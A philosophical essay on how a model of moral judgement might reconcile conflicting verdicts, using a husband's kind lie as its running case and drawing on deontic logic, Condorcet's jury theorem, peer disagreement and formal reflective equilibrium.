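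Horty starts with a person's reasons and looks for extensions, which are sets of conclusions that the reasons support and that fit together. The husband's reasons support two extensions, one containing "tell the truth" and the other "spare her feelings". A review of Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes two ways of getting from extensions to requirements. On what it calls the credulous approach, an act is required if at least one extension supports it. The husband is then required to tell the truth and required to spare her feelings, but he isn't required to do both together, because no extension contains both. On the sceptical approach, an act is required only if every extension supports it, so he is required only to do one or the other. Smith's reasons fit together in a single extension, so both approaches imply that he ought to perform alternative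 service.

This solves the problem that Williams left, but the logic requires more information than a list of verdicts, because the reasons that support each requirement determine which requirements may combine. The survey on lying recorded only whether people thought the lie wrong, so nobody could build Horty's extensions from its answers.

Other logicians assign values to acts. Glavaničová and Pascucci describe three systems by Kulicki and Trypuz (2016) in which an act may be obligatory, forbidden or neutral. Honesty makes the husband's lie forbidden, and kindness makes it obligatory. When these values conflict, the "pessimistic" system treats the act as forbidden and the "optimistic" system treats it as obligatory. Either system settles what the husband should do, but its verdict would be the same if the lie were the only way to save his wife's life. The third system adds a fourth value,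 "conflicting", which describes the problem accurately but doesn't resolve it.

Paraconsistent logics go further and allow a contradiction, such as "the lie is forbidden" and "the lie is not forbidden", without letting every statement follow from it. To block the proof about burning down the house, many of them reject the step from "P or Q" and "not P" to Q. Smith uses the same step to get from "fight or serve" and "don't fight" to "serve", so a model that drops it everywhere also loses much of its ordinary reasoning. A paraconsistent model could store all 100 people's answers unchanged and still draw some conclusions from them, but it would return both yes and no if the husband asked whether the lie was forbidden.

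A coherent model can therefore contain the verdicts "required" and "forbidden" for the same act if its builder accepts one of these drawbacks. In *Ethics, Logical Consistency, and Practical Deliberation*, Matchett (2011) argues in reply to Beirlaen that even the most sophisticated deontic logic will leave out much of everyday moral reasoning.

### The case against genuine dilemmas

Many philosophers would rather keep the logic and deny that the husband is really required to do both things. Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory allows no genuine dilemmas. One reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, is that a theory should guide action, and a theory with dilemmas recommends acts that nobody can perform together. Another is that accepting dilemmas leads to logical paradoxes. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, argues that the paradoxes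 which do not depend on the combining rule and "ought implies can" have more secure foundations, and takes them as grounds for scepticism about dilemmas.

Defenders of dilemmas point to hard cases, but a choice can be hard only because the person cannot tell which of two requirements is stronger. Sartre's student, for example, may not know whether he would make any difference to the war. The defenders have a better example when the same duty applies equally to both options. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live, and says that both will die if she refuses. Ranking duties cannot help her, because she owes the same duty to each child.

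Opponents reply that Sophie is required to save one child or the other, but not either one in particular. This is a natural view of a swimmer's duty when only one of two drowning strangers can be rescued. The view also blocks both arguments at the start, since "T or S is required" implies neither "T is required" nor "S is required". Brink accepts that some conflicts have no solution, but holds that the only obligation in such a conflict is to satisfy one side or the other.

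The same reply applies to incommensurable values, which no common scale can rank. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* explains Thomas Nagel's argument that conflicts between different sources of value may be impossible to resolve because the sources cannot always be compared. Incommensurability is different from a tie. If the reasons for telling the truth and for lying were exactly equal, a small extra reason for honesty, such as a slight chance that the wife would find out anyway, would settle the matter. If they were incommensurable, it might not. A model that gives each option a single numerical score can represent a tie but not incommensurability, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Whether the reasons are tied or incommensurable, a model can consistently permit him to choose either option.

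Williams and Marcus also appealed to guilt. Sophie will feel guilty whichever child she saves, and we would think less of her if she didn't. If guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, she does wrong either way. Opponents answer that this argument assumes its conclusion, since the appropriate feeling might be regret. An army medic who amputates a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain she caused without thinking she acted wrongly. People can also feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong, as a careful driver might after killing a child who sledded under his car.

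These replies show that neither examples nor guilt can establish that there are dilemmas, but they don't rule dilemmas out. The "one or the other" answer is less convincing when every option seems forbidden, as in Sophie's case, than when two good acts compete. It also gives Sophie the same kind of verdict as someone choosing between two charities, so a model that recorded only the verdict would leave out what makes her choice terrible.

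### Duties that compete and one final verdict

Ross's theory includes both the verdict and the conflicting duties behind it, which he called prima facie duties and many philosophers now call pro tanto duties. In Nair's example, a woman who has promised to meet a friend for lunch sees someone drowning on the way. She has a pro tanto duty to keep the promise and another to save the swimmer, and all things considered she ought to save the swimmer. The principle of deontic consistency applies only to what she ought to do all things considered, so her conflicting duties do not violate it. Giordani (2020) builds a deontic logic on the same idea, deriving consistent obligations from reasons that may be inconsistent.

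Value pluralism holds that there are several principles, that they can conflict, and that no fixed order settles every conflict. Having several principles is not enough for pluralism. Allegri (2022), in *Conflicting Values and Moral Pluralism in Normative Ethics*, notes that one could turn any finite list of principles into a single principle by writing "and" between them. Even a ranking of the principles would not always settle a conflict. If the highest principle favours one act while two lower ones favour another, the ranking doesn't show whether the two together outweigh the one.

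In his main argument for pluralism, Allegri imagines two acts with exactly the same good and bad effects, one of which keeps an agreement while the other breaks it. Utilitarianism implies that they are equally right, but most of us would say that the person should keep the agreement, even if breaking it did very slightly more good. The argument relies on judgements about cases, as Allegri acknowledges when he compares considered judgements to the data used to test a scientific theory. A utilitarian who distrusts those judgements will not accept the conclusion.

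For the lie, a pluralist model might record the duties not to deceive and not to cause pain, with the final verdict "forbidden". The husband should then tell the truth, but the outweighed duty still gives him a reason to choose his words carefully and to comfort her afterwards. Ross similarly thought that a person who breaks a trivial promise in order to help someone in need should then make it up to the person he let down.

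It is hard to get from the duties to a verdict. Pluralists say that this takes judgement, and Allegri thinks it is good that moral theories cannot work as handbooks of answers. But a program needs some procedure for weighing duties. The 60 and the 40 might agree about both duties and disagree only about which is weightier, and their answers don't measure weight. One alternative is to write exceptions into the principles, such as "do not lie unless the truth would cause severe pain". Knoks compares formal models of the weighing view and the exceptions view, and finds them closer than they may seem. On either view, somebody has to decide how much pain justifies a lie.

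### Verdicts relative to a standard

A model can also treat each verdict as relative to a culture or a moral code. Suppose spouses in one community put honesty first, while those in another put protecting each other first. It can then be true both that the first community's standard forbids the lie and that the second's requires it, because the two claims are about different standards.

In *Embedding Ethics Into Artificial Intelligence*, Peterson (2024) attributes to Plato the objection that relativism is contradictory, because if moral judgement depends on each person's conception of ethics, the same act can be both good and bad. The contradiction disappears once we state the standard behind each verdict. Peterson also objects that people can criticise their own values, which they could not do without a standard outside those values. A relativist could reply that people criticise some of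 their values in the light of others. Peterson answers that evaluating all of one's values would still require an external standpoint. But it isn't clear that anyone ever does this.

Relative verdicts guide a person who has already chosen a standard. If the husband wants to live by the code of the community that puts honesty first, he should not lie. If he and his wife come from different communities, the model gives him two answers, and he needs a further rule to choose between them. Attaching each verdict to an individual's own standard would be even less helpful, because everyone who asked would get back the view they already held. Relative verdicts also risk turning the model back into a description of what the community accepts, and that description gives the husband a reason to act only if he ought to follow the community's standard.

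Two people with different standards may also get in each other's way. The husband's code might require him to hide the truth while her sister's requires her to reveal it. Each has clear instructions, but they can't both succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry reports that opponents of dilemmas disagree about how much conflicts between people matter. These conflicts are most troubling when a single theory gives both people their instructions.

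### A probability for each verdict

The remaining option is to assign each verdict a probability of being correct. A model might assign 0.6 to the lie being forbidden and 0.4 to its being permitted but not required. This is consistent because the model asserts neither verdict outright, and the probabilities add up to 1. It represents what the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry calls an epistemic conflict, in which one requirement may prevail but the person doesn't know which. It cannot represent a genuine dilemma unless the model includes "both required and forbidden" as a possibility.

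These numbers are not the proportions in the survey. Treating the share of people who call the lie wrong as the probability that it is wrong would require a reason to think that people's answers are reliable to exactly that degree.

Probabilities can guide the husband without settling which verdict is right. If the lie is either forbidden or merely permitted, he can avoid any risk of wrongdoing by telling the truth, even if the probability of "forbidden" is only 0.1. But if 0.4 is the probability that the lie is required, he might do wrong either way, so he has to compare how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that telling the truth when he ought to lie is twice as bad as lying when he ought to tell the truth. Lying then has an expected badness of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and telling the truth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. If he wants to minimise expected badness, he should lie, although the lie is more likely forbidden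 than required. The comparison of the two mistakes is a moral judgement that cannot be derived from the probabilities, and it becomes harder when the probabilities express confidence in entire moral theories.

The probabilities for different cases also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the verdict that the husband's lie is forbidden and 0.45 to the same verdict on his wife's identical lie to him. Each number is acceptable by itself, but together they imply at least a 15% chance that one lie is forbidden and the other isn't. If the model treats it as certain that the two lies are alike in every morally relevant respect, that chance has to be zero.

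## What are conflicting judgements evidence of?

A model builder has to know what the survey's 60–40 split is evidence of before putting a probability on the verdict about the lie. The split could come from 100 people who share a moral outlook but make different guesses about the facts, or from two camps that agree on all the facts but care about different things. Better information would resolve the disagreement in the first case but not in the second.

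### Where a 60/40 split could come from

Some respondents may have answered without reading the question. Careless answers to a yes-or-no question should fall about evenly on each side, which pulls any result towards 50/50. If every attentive person thought the lie wrong, 80 of the 100 would have had to answer at random to produce 40 noes. If only 20 answered at random, the attentive 80 would have split 50 to 30, and the builder should work from an estimate of 62.5% instead of 60%.

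People may also have read the same words differently. Talat and colleagues point to a phrase that Delphi's builders used, "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", which could mean stabbing a person who has a cheeseburger or using the cheeseburger as the weapon. Two people who give opposite answers to such a phrase may agree about both acts. The builder should then split the text into two cases and ask again.

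A clear description can still omit a detail that matters. "He lied to his wife to protect her feelings" leaves open whether the lie concerned a haircut or an affair, so each respondent has to imagine the rest. Talat and colleagues complain that Delphi's inputs, such as "stealing money if you are bored", have almost no context. They cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. When a detail like this is missing, a model should respond with a clarifying question or a conditional verdict, such as that the lie is permitted if it concerned a haircut and forbidden if it concerned an affair.

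Even when the description is complete, people can disagree about what will happen next. If the 60 expect the wife to find out and the 40 don't, the two groups may hold the same moral views. The builder then needs a good forecast, and a moral survey is a poor way to get one.

Correcting moral data for bias introduces moral assumptions into the data. Suppose respondents are more lenient towards a lying husband than towards a lying wife. To correct for this, a model builder must first decide that the liar's sex is morally irrelevant. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* notes that such a claim is itself part of a moral theory, although some factors seem irrelevant on a very wide range of theories.

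If individuals waver, one answer from each is weak evidence even of what that person thinks. A person who wavers might be unsure, in which case the model should have low confidence, or indifferent, in which case she may think, on reflection, that either choice is permitted.

Finally, the 60 may care more about honesty and the 40 more about kindness. More answers, clearer wording and better forecasts will not remove this kind of split. The builder has to find an argument for one weighting, state the standard the verdict relies on, or settle it by a procedure such as a vote.

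### Telling the sources apart

A single survey cannot distinguish these sources, but a study that changes one thing at a time can.

| Suspected source | What the researcher does | Result that supports the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Adds questions with an obvious answer | Without the people who fail them, the split is more lopsided |
| Ambiguous wording | Asks people to restate the case | Opposite answers go with different restatements |
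| Missing context | Supplies the detail | People agree about each fuller version |
| Factual beliefs | Asks for forecasts, then tells everyone the same outcome | Answers follow the forecasts, and converge once the outcome is known |
| Bias | Shows the same people the case with one feature swapped | They change their answers |
| Instability | Repeats the question days later | Individuals change their answers with no new information |
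| Basic values | Does all of the above, and asks about other cases | The split remains, and answers elsewhere predict who is on which side |

Basic values come last because they are largely what is left when the other explanations fail. A researcher who skips a test will attribute too much of the disagreement to basic values. She may also need to vary the type of question. In six studies with 719 participants, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found that which of two acts people judge more moral can depend on how the researcher asks for the judgement (*Moral preference reversals*).

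Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) ran part of such a study in *Moral Safety in LLMs* while preparing test material for language models. Three annotators each read 100 everyday dilemmas, such as a teacher seeing a close friend and colleague bully students. They first chose what the person facing the dilemma should do based on the text alone, then chose again after reading a bad consequence of each option. They also said which option was better for a particular person in the story, in this example the friend, who would benefit if the teacher stayed silent.

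The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is (P − C)/(1 − C), where P is how often annotators agree and C is how often they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.92 for judgements of which option was better for the person and 0.32 for judgements of what to do. The latter rose only to 0.36 after everyone had read the same consequences. Each pair of annotators agreed about what to do in roughly two out of three dilemmas, compared with about one in two by chance.

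The annotators are very unlikely to have reached 0.92 on the question about benefit if they were careless or confused by the texts, so most of their disagreement about what to do needs another explanation. Different expectations about the consequences don't seem to explain it, since giving everyone the same consequences made little difference. But there were only three annotators, they read only one bad consequence per option, and they may have been reluctant to change a choice they had already made.

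*Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) provides a different kind of evidence against carelessness. Its annotators had to name the values behind political and social arguments. For the claim that a multi-party system brings fresh ideas, for example, one annotator might name equal opportunity while another named achievement and security. The researchers trained a language model to predict from an argument's text whether four annotators would disagree about a given value. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1, was 0.80, against 0.51 for random guessing. Purely random slips would not depend on the text, so nobody could predict them from it. But ambiguous texts or one annotator with unusual habits would also make disagreement predictable. The annotators were also identifying values rather than judging acts.

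### How often people agree with themselves

Asking everyone the same question twice shows how much of a split lies within people rather than between them. If a person answers "wrong" with probability *p*, two of her answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². For 100 torn people who each say "wrong" six times out of ten, this probability is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. For 60 people who always say "wrong" and 40 who never do, it is 1, even though both groups would split about 60 to 40 if asked only once.

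The kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues falls between these extremes. In its larger part, 52 of the 82 recruits gave enough answers for analysis, and they saw each repeated pair of patients up to 20 times. On the pair that divided answers 63.2% to 36.8%, participants gave their own more frequent answer 85.8% of the time on average, and more than a third of them never changed their answer. From the reported mean and spread, we can estimate that two answers from the same person would match about 80% of the time, and two answers from different people about 53%. By that estimate, a little over half of the variation in answers came from differences between people, and the rest came from individuals changing their answers.

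Boerstler and colleagues then looked for causes of the instability. They had already excluded sessions in which a participant failed an attention check, and they found no sign that the remaining instability came from haste. On the contested pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. On one pair, these took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for usual answers. The number of differences between the patients did not explain much either. The patients in one uncontroversial pair differed in all five features, and answers to it were 99% stable.

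Closeness explained more. For each participant, the researchers estimated how much weight she gave to each feature, such as years of life gained, by fitting the equation

log(P(A) / P(B)) = Σ β × (A's value − B's value),

where P(A) is the probability that she chooses patient A, β is the weight of a feature, and the sum runs over the features. When the weighted totals for two patients are close, the two probabilities are close as well, and her answers should vary. On the contested pairs, people's answers were indeed more stable where their totals were further apart (a rank correlation of 0.54). The researchers estimated the weights partly from the repeated pairs themselves, so some of this association may be built in.

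The researchers also trained a separate model on each session of each participant. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. Because each session provides few examples, models of the same person would differ somewhat even if that person's views never changed. When the researchers simulated a participant who applied one fixed rule throughout, the models agreed on 88.6% of pairs. The 73.4% figure is also a little high for this comparison, since the models of different people were trained on every session. Still, anyone who surveys a person only once to learn their moral outlook may be recording a good deal of what that person happened to think that day.

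This may be less true of people's general commitments. Luttrell and Togans (2021), in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, ran five studies of attitudes to 19 topics and found that attitudes were more stable when people saw them as more morally based. But Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgements about sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two general moral questionnaires. When people changed their minds, reasons did not easily explain the change.

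### Judgements as readings of a moral fact

On the measurement view, a moral question has a correct answer, and each person's judgement is a noisy measurement of it. A theorem published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 gives those who hold this view a reason to count how many people give each answer.

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that an odd number *n* of judges vote on it. Each judge is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is greater than 0.5, then by Condorcet's theorem the probability that the majority is right increases with *n* and approaches 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls these two conclusions increasing reliability and asymptotic infallibility.

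For 101 judges, a majority is at least 51, so the probability that it is right is

Σ C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k), for k from 51 to 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* judges are right. With p = 0.6 this comes to about 98%. Three such judges would reach only 65%, and one judge 60%. But the same arithmetic punishes judges who are slightly worse than a coin. With p = 0.4, the majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time, and adding judges makes it worse.

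We can also use the theorem in reverse, to infer from the survey whether the lie is wrong. Suppose that before the survey the lie was as likely to be wrong as not, and that respondents are independent and each have a 0.6 probability of being right. Each "wrong" answer then multiplies the odds that the lie is wrong by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each "not wrong" answer divides them by 1.5. After 60 "wrong" answers and 40 "not wrong" answers, the odds are 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,300 to 1. So on the measurement view, a 60% majority can be almost conclusive evidence.

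If each respondent is right with probability 0.4, however, the odds are about 3,300 to 1 that the lie is *not* wrong. We can't choose between these conclusions from the split alone, because we would expect 60 yeses and 40 noes whether the lie is wrong and people are right 60% of the time, or it is not wrong and they are right 40% of the time.

### When judges share an influence

Condorcet's judges must also be independent, and respondents can fail this condition even if they never meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists influences that voters may share, including evidence, language, concepts, and even a noisy room. An influence that misleads one voter probably misleads others who share it.

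Suppose that all 101 judges grew up with the same stories about marriage. On three questions out of four, the stories favor the right answer, and each judge is right with probability 0.7. On the fourth, they favor the wrong answer, and each judge is right with probability 0.3. A single judge is right 60% of the time overall, since 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. But the majority is almost certain to be right when the stories help and almost certain to be wrong when they mislead, so it is right about 75% of the time instead of 98%. A million judges with the same upbringing would do no better. For the survey, the odds that the lie is wrong fall from 3,300:1 to about 3:1.

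Dietrich and List prove that as a jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the shared evidence is not misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) later say that real voters "notoriously" violate independence, and they derive a more modest theorem that large crowds are fallible but do better than small groups.

A builder who accepts the measurement view therefore has a reason to want diverse respondents. The benefit comes from people whose mistakes have different causes, so 1,000 more annotators with the same background as Delphi's would add less than a few hundred with other backgrounds, provided those few hundred are also fairly reliable. According to the encyclopedia, adding less competent judges can make a majority less likely to be right.

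### The weight of an ox

Talat and colleagues reject the measurement view altogether. They recall a famous contest where the average guess of an ox's weight came very close. They argue that crowds suit such tasks because an ox has a single weight that somebody can check, whereas a moral question has no single answer. They call treating morality like the weight of an ox a "category error". They add that the average of people's opinions tends to reflect the status quo, and they quote John Stuart Mill on beliefs that everyone in one age held and the next found absurd. Their examples include the defence of slavery in the nineteenth century. People overcame such views through argument and dissent, and Talat and colleagues use the phrase "populism without democracy" for a model that leaves no place for either because it turns the present average into a norm.

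This objection combines two claims, that moral questions have no single correct answer and that nobody can check the answer. A moral realist, who thinks that there are moral truths independent of what people think or do, can reject the first and accept the second. An ox would have had a weight before anyone invented scales. The realist can also use the example of slavery, since to say that most people were *mistaken* about it seems to presuppose something for them to be mistaken about. (An anti-realist may reply that she is condemning slavery by her own standards, and that she needs no others.)

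The stronger objection to the measurement view is that moral judgements can't be checked independently, and it applies even if realism is true. A farmer with scales can find out who guesses weights well, whether the crowd tends to guess too high, and whether it beats a single expert. A model builder has no comparable way to check whether a lie was wrong, so she can't distinguish respondents who are right 60% of the time from those who are right 40%. She could test them on cases where she is sure of the answer, but being sure doesn't show that she is right, since people who defended slavery would have been sure too.

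According to Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, realists need only claim that some moral truths are objective. A model builder could therefore treat survey answers about torture as measurements of moral truth, but not answers about a kind lie. She would need some way to decide which questions have objective answers, and the amount of disagreement is an unreliable guide, because people have disagreed even about slavery.

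Anti-realists differ over what moral data are. A constructivist thinks that people make moral facts, for example through principles they would agree on. She can still use Condorcet's theorem, because according to the encyclopedia it requires only that the correct answer doesn't depend on the vote itself. If a society already has a norm about kind lies, its members' answers may be noisy readings of that norm. But if the survey result itself makes the lie wrong, the majority is right by definition and the theorem is no help in showing that it is. A relativist can likewise treat answers as readings of a particular community's code, as long as the builder doesn't pool answers from two communities. An expressivist, who thinks that moral judgements express attitudes such as disapproval, may think the survey measures only those attitudes. She could still favour following the majority as a fair way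 to decide, though not as a way to find the truth. For a nihilist, who thinks that nothing is morally wrong, the 60 are mistaken and the survey measures how common the mistake is.

The split might also be evidence in the dispute between these positions. Anti-realists often argue that if there were objective moral facts, informed people would agree more than they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* reports that philosophers have also used disagreement to support realism. People who argue about the lie do seem to assume that they cannot all be right. A common reply to the anti-realist argument is that philosophers disagree about anti-realism at least as persistently as people disagree about lying, so if persistent disagreement showed that there was no fact, there would be no fact about whether anti-realism was true. A survey can help with the narrower question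 of how much disagreement remains after people have the same information.

### Disagreement among equally informed people

Suppose the husband thinks that the lie is wrong and a friend thinks that it isn't. She knows everything he knows about the lie, has thought about it as carefully and is in general as good a judge. Philosophers call two such people epistemic peers. Should he become less confident?

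Those who say yes, often called conciliationists, usually begin with the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out what each person owes, and one gets £31 and the other £33. Neither should simply trust her own figure. If each is right with probability *p*, independently of the other, and only two answers are possible, then each has the same probability, *p*(1 − *p*), of being right while the other is wrong. Once they know that they disagree, each answer has a probability of one half, however reliable they are.

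Their opponents hold that he may keep his confidence if he has in fact reasoned well. They also argue that morality is unlike arithmetic because he has no neutral way to identify a peer. He can check his friend's arithmetic on other sums, but he can assess her other moral judgements only by making his own. If she also defended fraud and cruelty, he would conclude that she was a bad judge, not that he should reconsider his view of fraud. Conciliationists answer that he may count her views on fraud against her but not her view of this lie, since otherwise anyone could dismiss every critic for disagreeing. The more of his other views she shares, the more her dissent should trouble him.

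A relativist may deny that such disagreement is troubling. Tersman (2026), in *Notes to Moral Disagreement*, mentions the reply that when equally placed speakers give different verdicts, each speaker's sentence has its own truth conditions, so both can be true. The husband can then remain confident that the lie is wrong by his standards, even though his friend disagrees.

If 100 peers split 60 to 40, and each judges independently and is right with probability 0.6, conciliation requires each of the 40 to conclude, at odds of about 3,300 to 1, that she is mistaken. If they all share the upbringing described above, the odds are only 3 to 1, and if most of the 60 are repeating what one admired teacher told them, the odds are lower still. How far dissent should lower a model's confidence therefore depends on how the dissenters formed their views as well as on how many there are.

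The weight of a disagreement also depends on whom the builder regards as a peer. Most builders would want 40 thoughtful dissenters to lower a model's confidence that the lie is wrong, but would not want 40 defenders of slavery to lower its confidence that slavery is wrong. Counting answers gives both groups the same weight. To weight them differently, the builder has to rely on other moral judgements, which may also be disputed.

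## How is a consistent theory built from inconsistent judgements?

One way to decide whose moral judgements to count is to look at how people judge and ignore what they conclude. Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) describes how to draw principles from the judgements of people chosen this way. He later developed reflective equilibrium, a method of revising judgements and principles in light of each other.

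### Rawls's decision procedure

Rawls wanted a reasonable method for deciding between competing interests. He thought the objectivity of ethics depends on whether such a method exists, not on whether moral codes vary around the world. His method begins with "competent moral judges". A competent judge has at least normal intelligence and knows the facts of the case and ordinary facts about the world. She looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to reconsider, and tries to allow for her own biases. She can also imagine what each person's interests mean to that person. Rawls left her moral views out of the definition because he wanted to support principles by showing that competent judges follow them. That argument would be circular if following those principles was what made a judge competent.

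Only a competent judge's "considered" judgements count. She must have nothing to fear or gain from her decision, and she must have looked into the facts and let everyone concerned state their side. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one that is not especially hard. She must feel certain of her answer and reach it without consciously applying a moral principle, since otherwise the principle would be tested against judgements it had produced. Competent judges at other times and places must also have generally judged similar cases the same way.

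This last condition would exclude the lie. Rawls thought it unreasonable to be confident in a judgement if competent people disagree about it, so neither the judgements of the 60 nor those of the 40 would count as considered. His procedure therefore removes much of the disagreement before anyone looks for a theory. The crowdworkers who labelled Delphi's data did not meet his conditions, because they judged short descriptions and could not investigate the facts or hear from the people involved.

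The next step is to find what Rawls calls an explication, a set of principles that any competent person could apply, case by case, and reach the same judgements as the judges reached without them. The principles don't have to explain why the judges decided as they did. Even one considered judgement counts against the principles if they contradict it or fail to cover it. Rawls also wants as few principles as possible, because a separate principle for each case would achieve nothing.

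He then tests whether the principles are reasonable. They should fit the considered judgements, and competent judges should come to accept them after open discussion. They should also settle cases that people currently find difficult, in a way that nearly all competent judges can accept. For example, judges who agree about a doctor's lie to a dying patient and about polite praise for a dull wedding speech may find that one principle covers both and also implies a verdict on the husband's lie. If 40% of them still reject that verdict after discussion, the principle has failed to settle the husband's case.

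Rawls's last test is whether a principle still seems reasonable when it conflicts with some of the considered judgements. For example, people often blame others for unavoidable character traits. When someone points out that this conflicts with the principle that nobody deserves blame for such traits, many decide that their judgement was wrong and the principle right. Rawls would like an explanation for the original mistake, such as a false belief or a bias, but he does not require one.

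Rawls moves straight to seven principles of justice without collecting judgements. He offers the principles as an explication and illustrates them with examples such as the Inquisition. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, complains that the result is more doctrinaire than the method should have allowed.

### Several rounds of revision

Reflective equilibrium centres on the conflict between principles and judgements. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) traces the idea to Nelson Goodman, who used it to justify rules of logical inference. Rawls named it and brought it into ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the judgements no longer have to concern particular cases but can have any level of generality. They differ from principles in that they are views a person actually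 holds, while principles are candidates for representing those views.

One of the 40 thinks that the husband's lie is not wrong. She also thinks that it would be wrong for his wife to tell him the same lie, and for a doctor to lie to a patient about her prognosis to spare her feelings.

She first tries the principle that a lie is not wrong if it spares someone pain. The principle fits her judgement about the husband but contradicts her judgement about the wife. The only difference she finds between the two lies is that she had expected more honesty from women. She doesn't want to defend that expectation, so she gives up her judgement about the wife.

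The principle also implies that the doctor's lie is not wrong. This time she keeps her judgement that it is wrong, because the patient needs the truth to decide how to spend her last months. She replaces the principle with a narrower one, that a lie told to spare someone pain is wrong if it hides something the person needs for an important decision, and otherwise isn't wrong.

She now tries to apply the new principle to the husband's lie but can't, because she doesn't know what the lie was about. The principle permits the lie if it was about a haircut but forbids it if it hid an affair, since his wife might want to leave him. She replaces her original judgement with these two more specific ones. She is comfortable with both, and her judgements are now consistent with her principle.

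One of the 60 could go through similar rounds and reach a view that is also consistent but still disagrees with the other person's. He might settle on the principle that lying is wrong unless it prevents serious harm, which forbids even the lie about the haircut.

So far, each of them has compared only judgements and principles, which philosophers call narrow reflective equilibrium. Norman Daniels proposed a wide version that also includes background theories, such as theories about what persons are or what morality does for a society. If the woman believes that honesty matters because people are entitled to run their own lives, her belief supports her distinction between the haircut and the affair. If she believes instead that it matters because marriages depend on complete trust, her belief supports his stricter principle. Such a theory gives her a further reason only if she has grounds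 for it other than her judgements about lies. The two people may also disagree about the theory.

### A formal model

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the back and forth between judgements and principles into a calculation. Their model contains a fixed list of sentences and their negations, together with the arguments that connect them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. She cannot accept both a sentence and its negation, but she can accept sentences whose implications contradict each other. Her theory is a set of sentences, called principles, which must be fully consistent.

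The authors' main example has seven sentences without any content. We can read them like this:

- s1: kindness comes before honesty
- s2: honesty comes before kindness
- s3: one should comfort a friend who is upset
- s4: the husband's lie is permitted
- s5: cruel lies are wrong
- s6: one should tell a friend that his poems are bad
- s7: one should own up when a shop gives too much change

Here s1 implies s3, s4, s5 and the negation of s6, while s2 implies s5, s6, s7 and the negation of s4.

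An "achievement function" scores each combination of commitments and theory:

Z = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness,

where the three weights add up to 1.

Account measures how well the theory matches the commitments. It is 1 − (D/7)², where D increases by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or does not imply, and by 0.3 for each consequence of the theory that the person has not accepted. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply many consequences. It is 1 − ((p − 1)/q)², where p is the number of principles and q is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves. Faithfulness is 1 − (E/7)², where E is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed.

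Suppose someone starts out accepting s2, s3, s4 and s5. She puts honesty before kindness but also thinks the husband's lie is permitted, which is a contradiction. With the weights Beisbart and colleagues chose (0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness), some of her options score as follows.

| Theory | Commitments | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
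| Kindness first (s1) | All that the theory implies; she gives up "honesty first" | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| Kindness first (s1) | The same, except that she keeps "honesty first" | 0.980 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 |
| Honesty first (s2) | All that the theory implies; she gives up s3 and s4 | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |
| s3, s4 and s5 as separate principles | All that the theory implies; she gives up "honesty first" | 1 | 0.750 | 0.980 | 0.860 |

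The option in the top row is the best of all possible states. In it, she resolves the contradiction by giving up a general commitment and keeping her judgement about the lie. But the option that keeps the contradiction scores only 0.005 less, and would score higher if faithfulness had more weight than account.

In the model, the person chooses the best theory for her current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats this until neither changes. No step lowers Z and there are only finitely many states, so the process always ends. It may not end at the highest possible Z, because she never changes her theory and her commitments in the same step. In 500 simulations with random starting commitments, it ended at the highest Z 95% of the time. Of those end states, 75% were "full" equilibria, in which the theory implies everything the person accepts and nothing else. In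 simulations that varied the weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

### Does the process lead to one consistent answer?

More than one state can have the best score. Suppose the person starts with s3, s4, s5, s6 and s7, which are consistent but belong to no single theory. "Kindness first" and "honesty first" then tie, and a random choice during the process decides which one she reaches. The two theories disagree about whether the husband's lie is permissible. Changing one judgement breaks the tie. If she had started out thinking that she need not tell her friend about his poems, "kindness first" would have won.

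This example also shows a drawback that the preference for simple theories can have. On the way to "honesty first", she adopts a theory with two principles, that honesty comes first (s2) and that one should comfort an upset friend (s3). She then drops s3 as a principle because the theory is simpler without it, and later as a commitment because the theory no longer implies it, even though nothing in her theory conflicts with comforting a friend. A value pluralist would say that she has lost a genuine duty for the sake of tidiness, and would want to give systematicity less weight.

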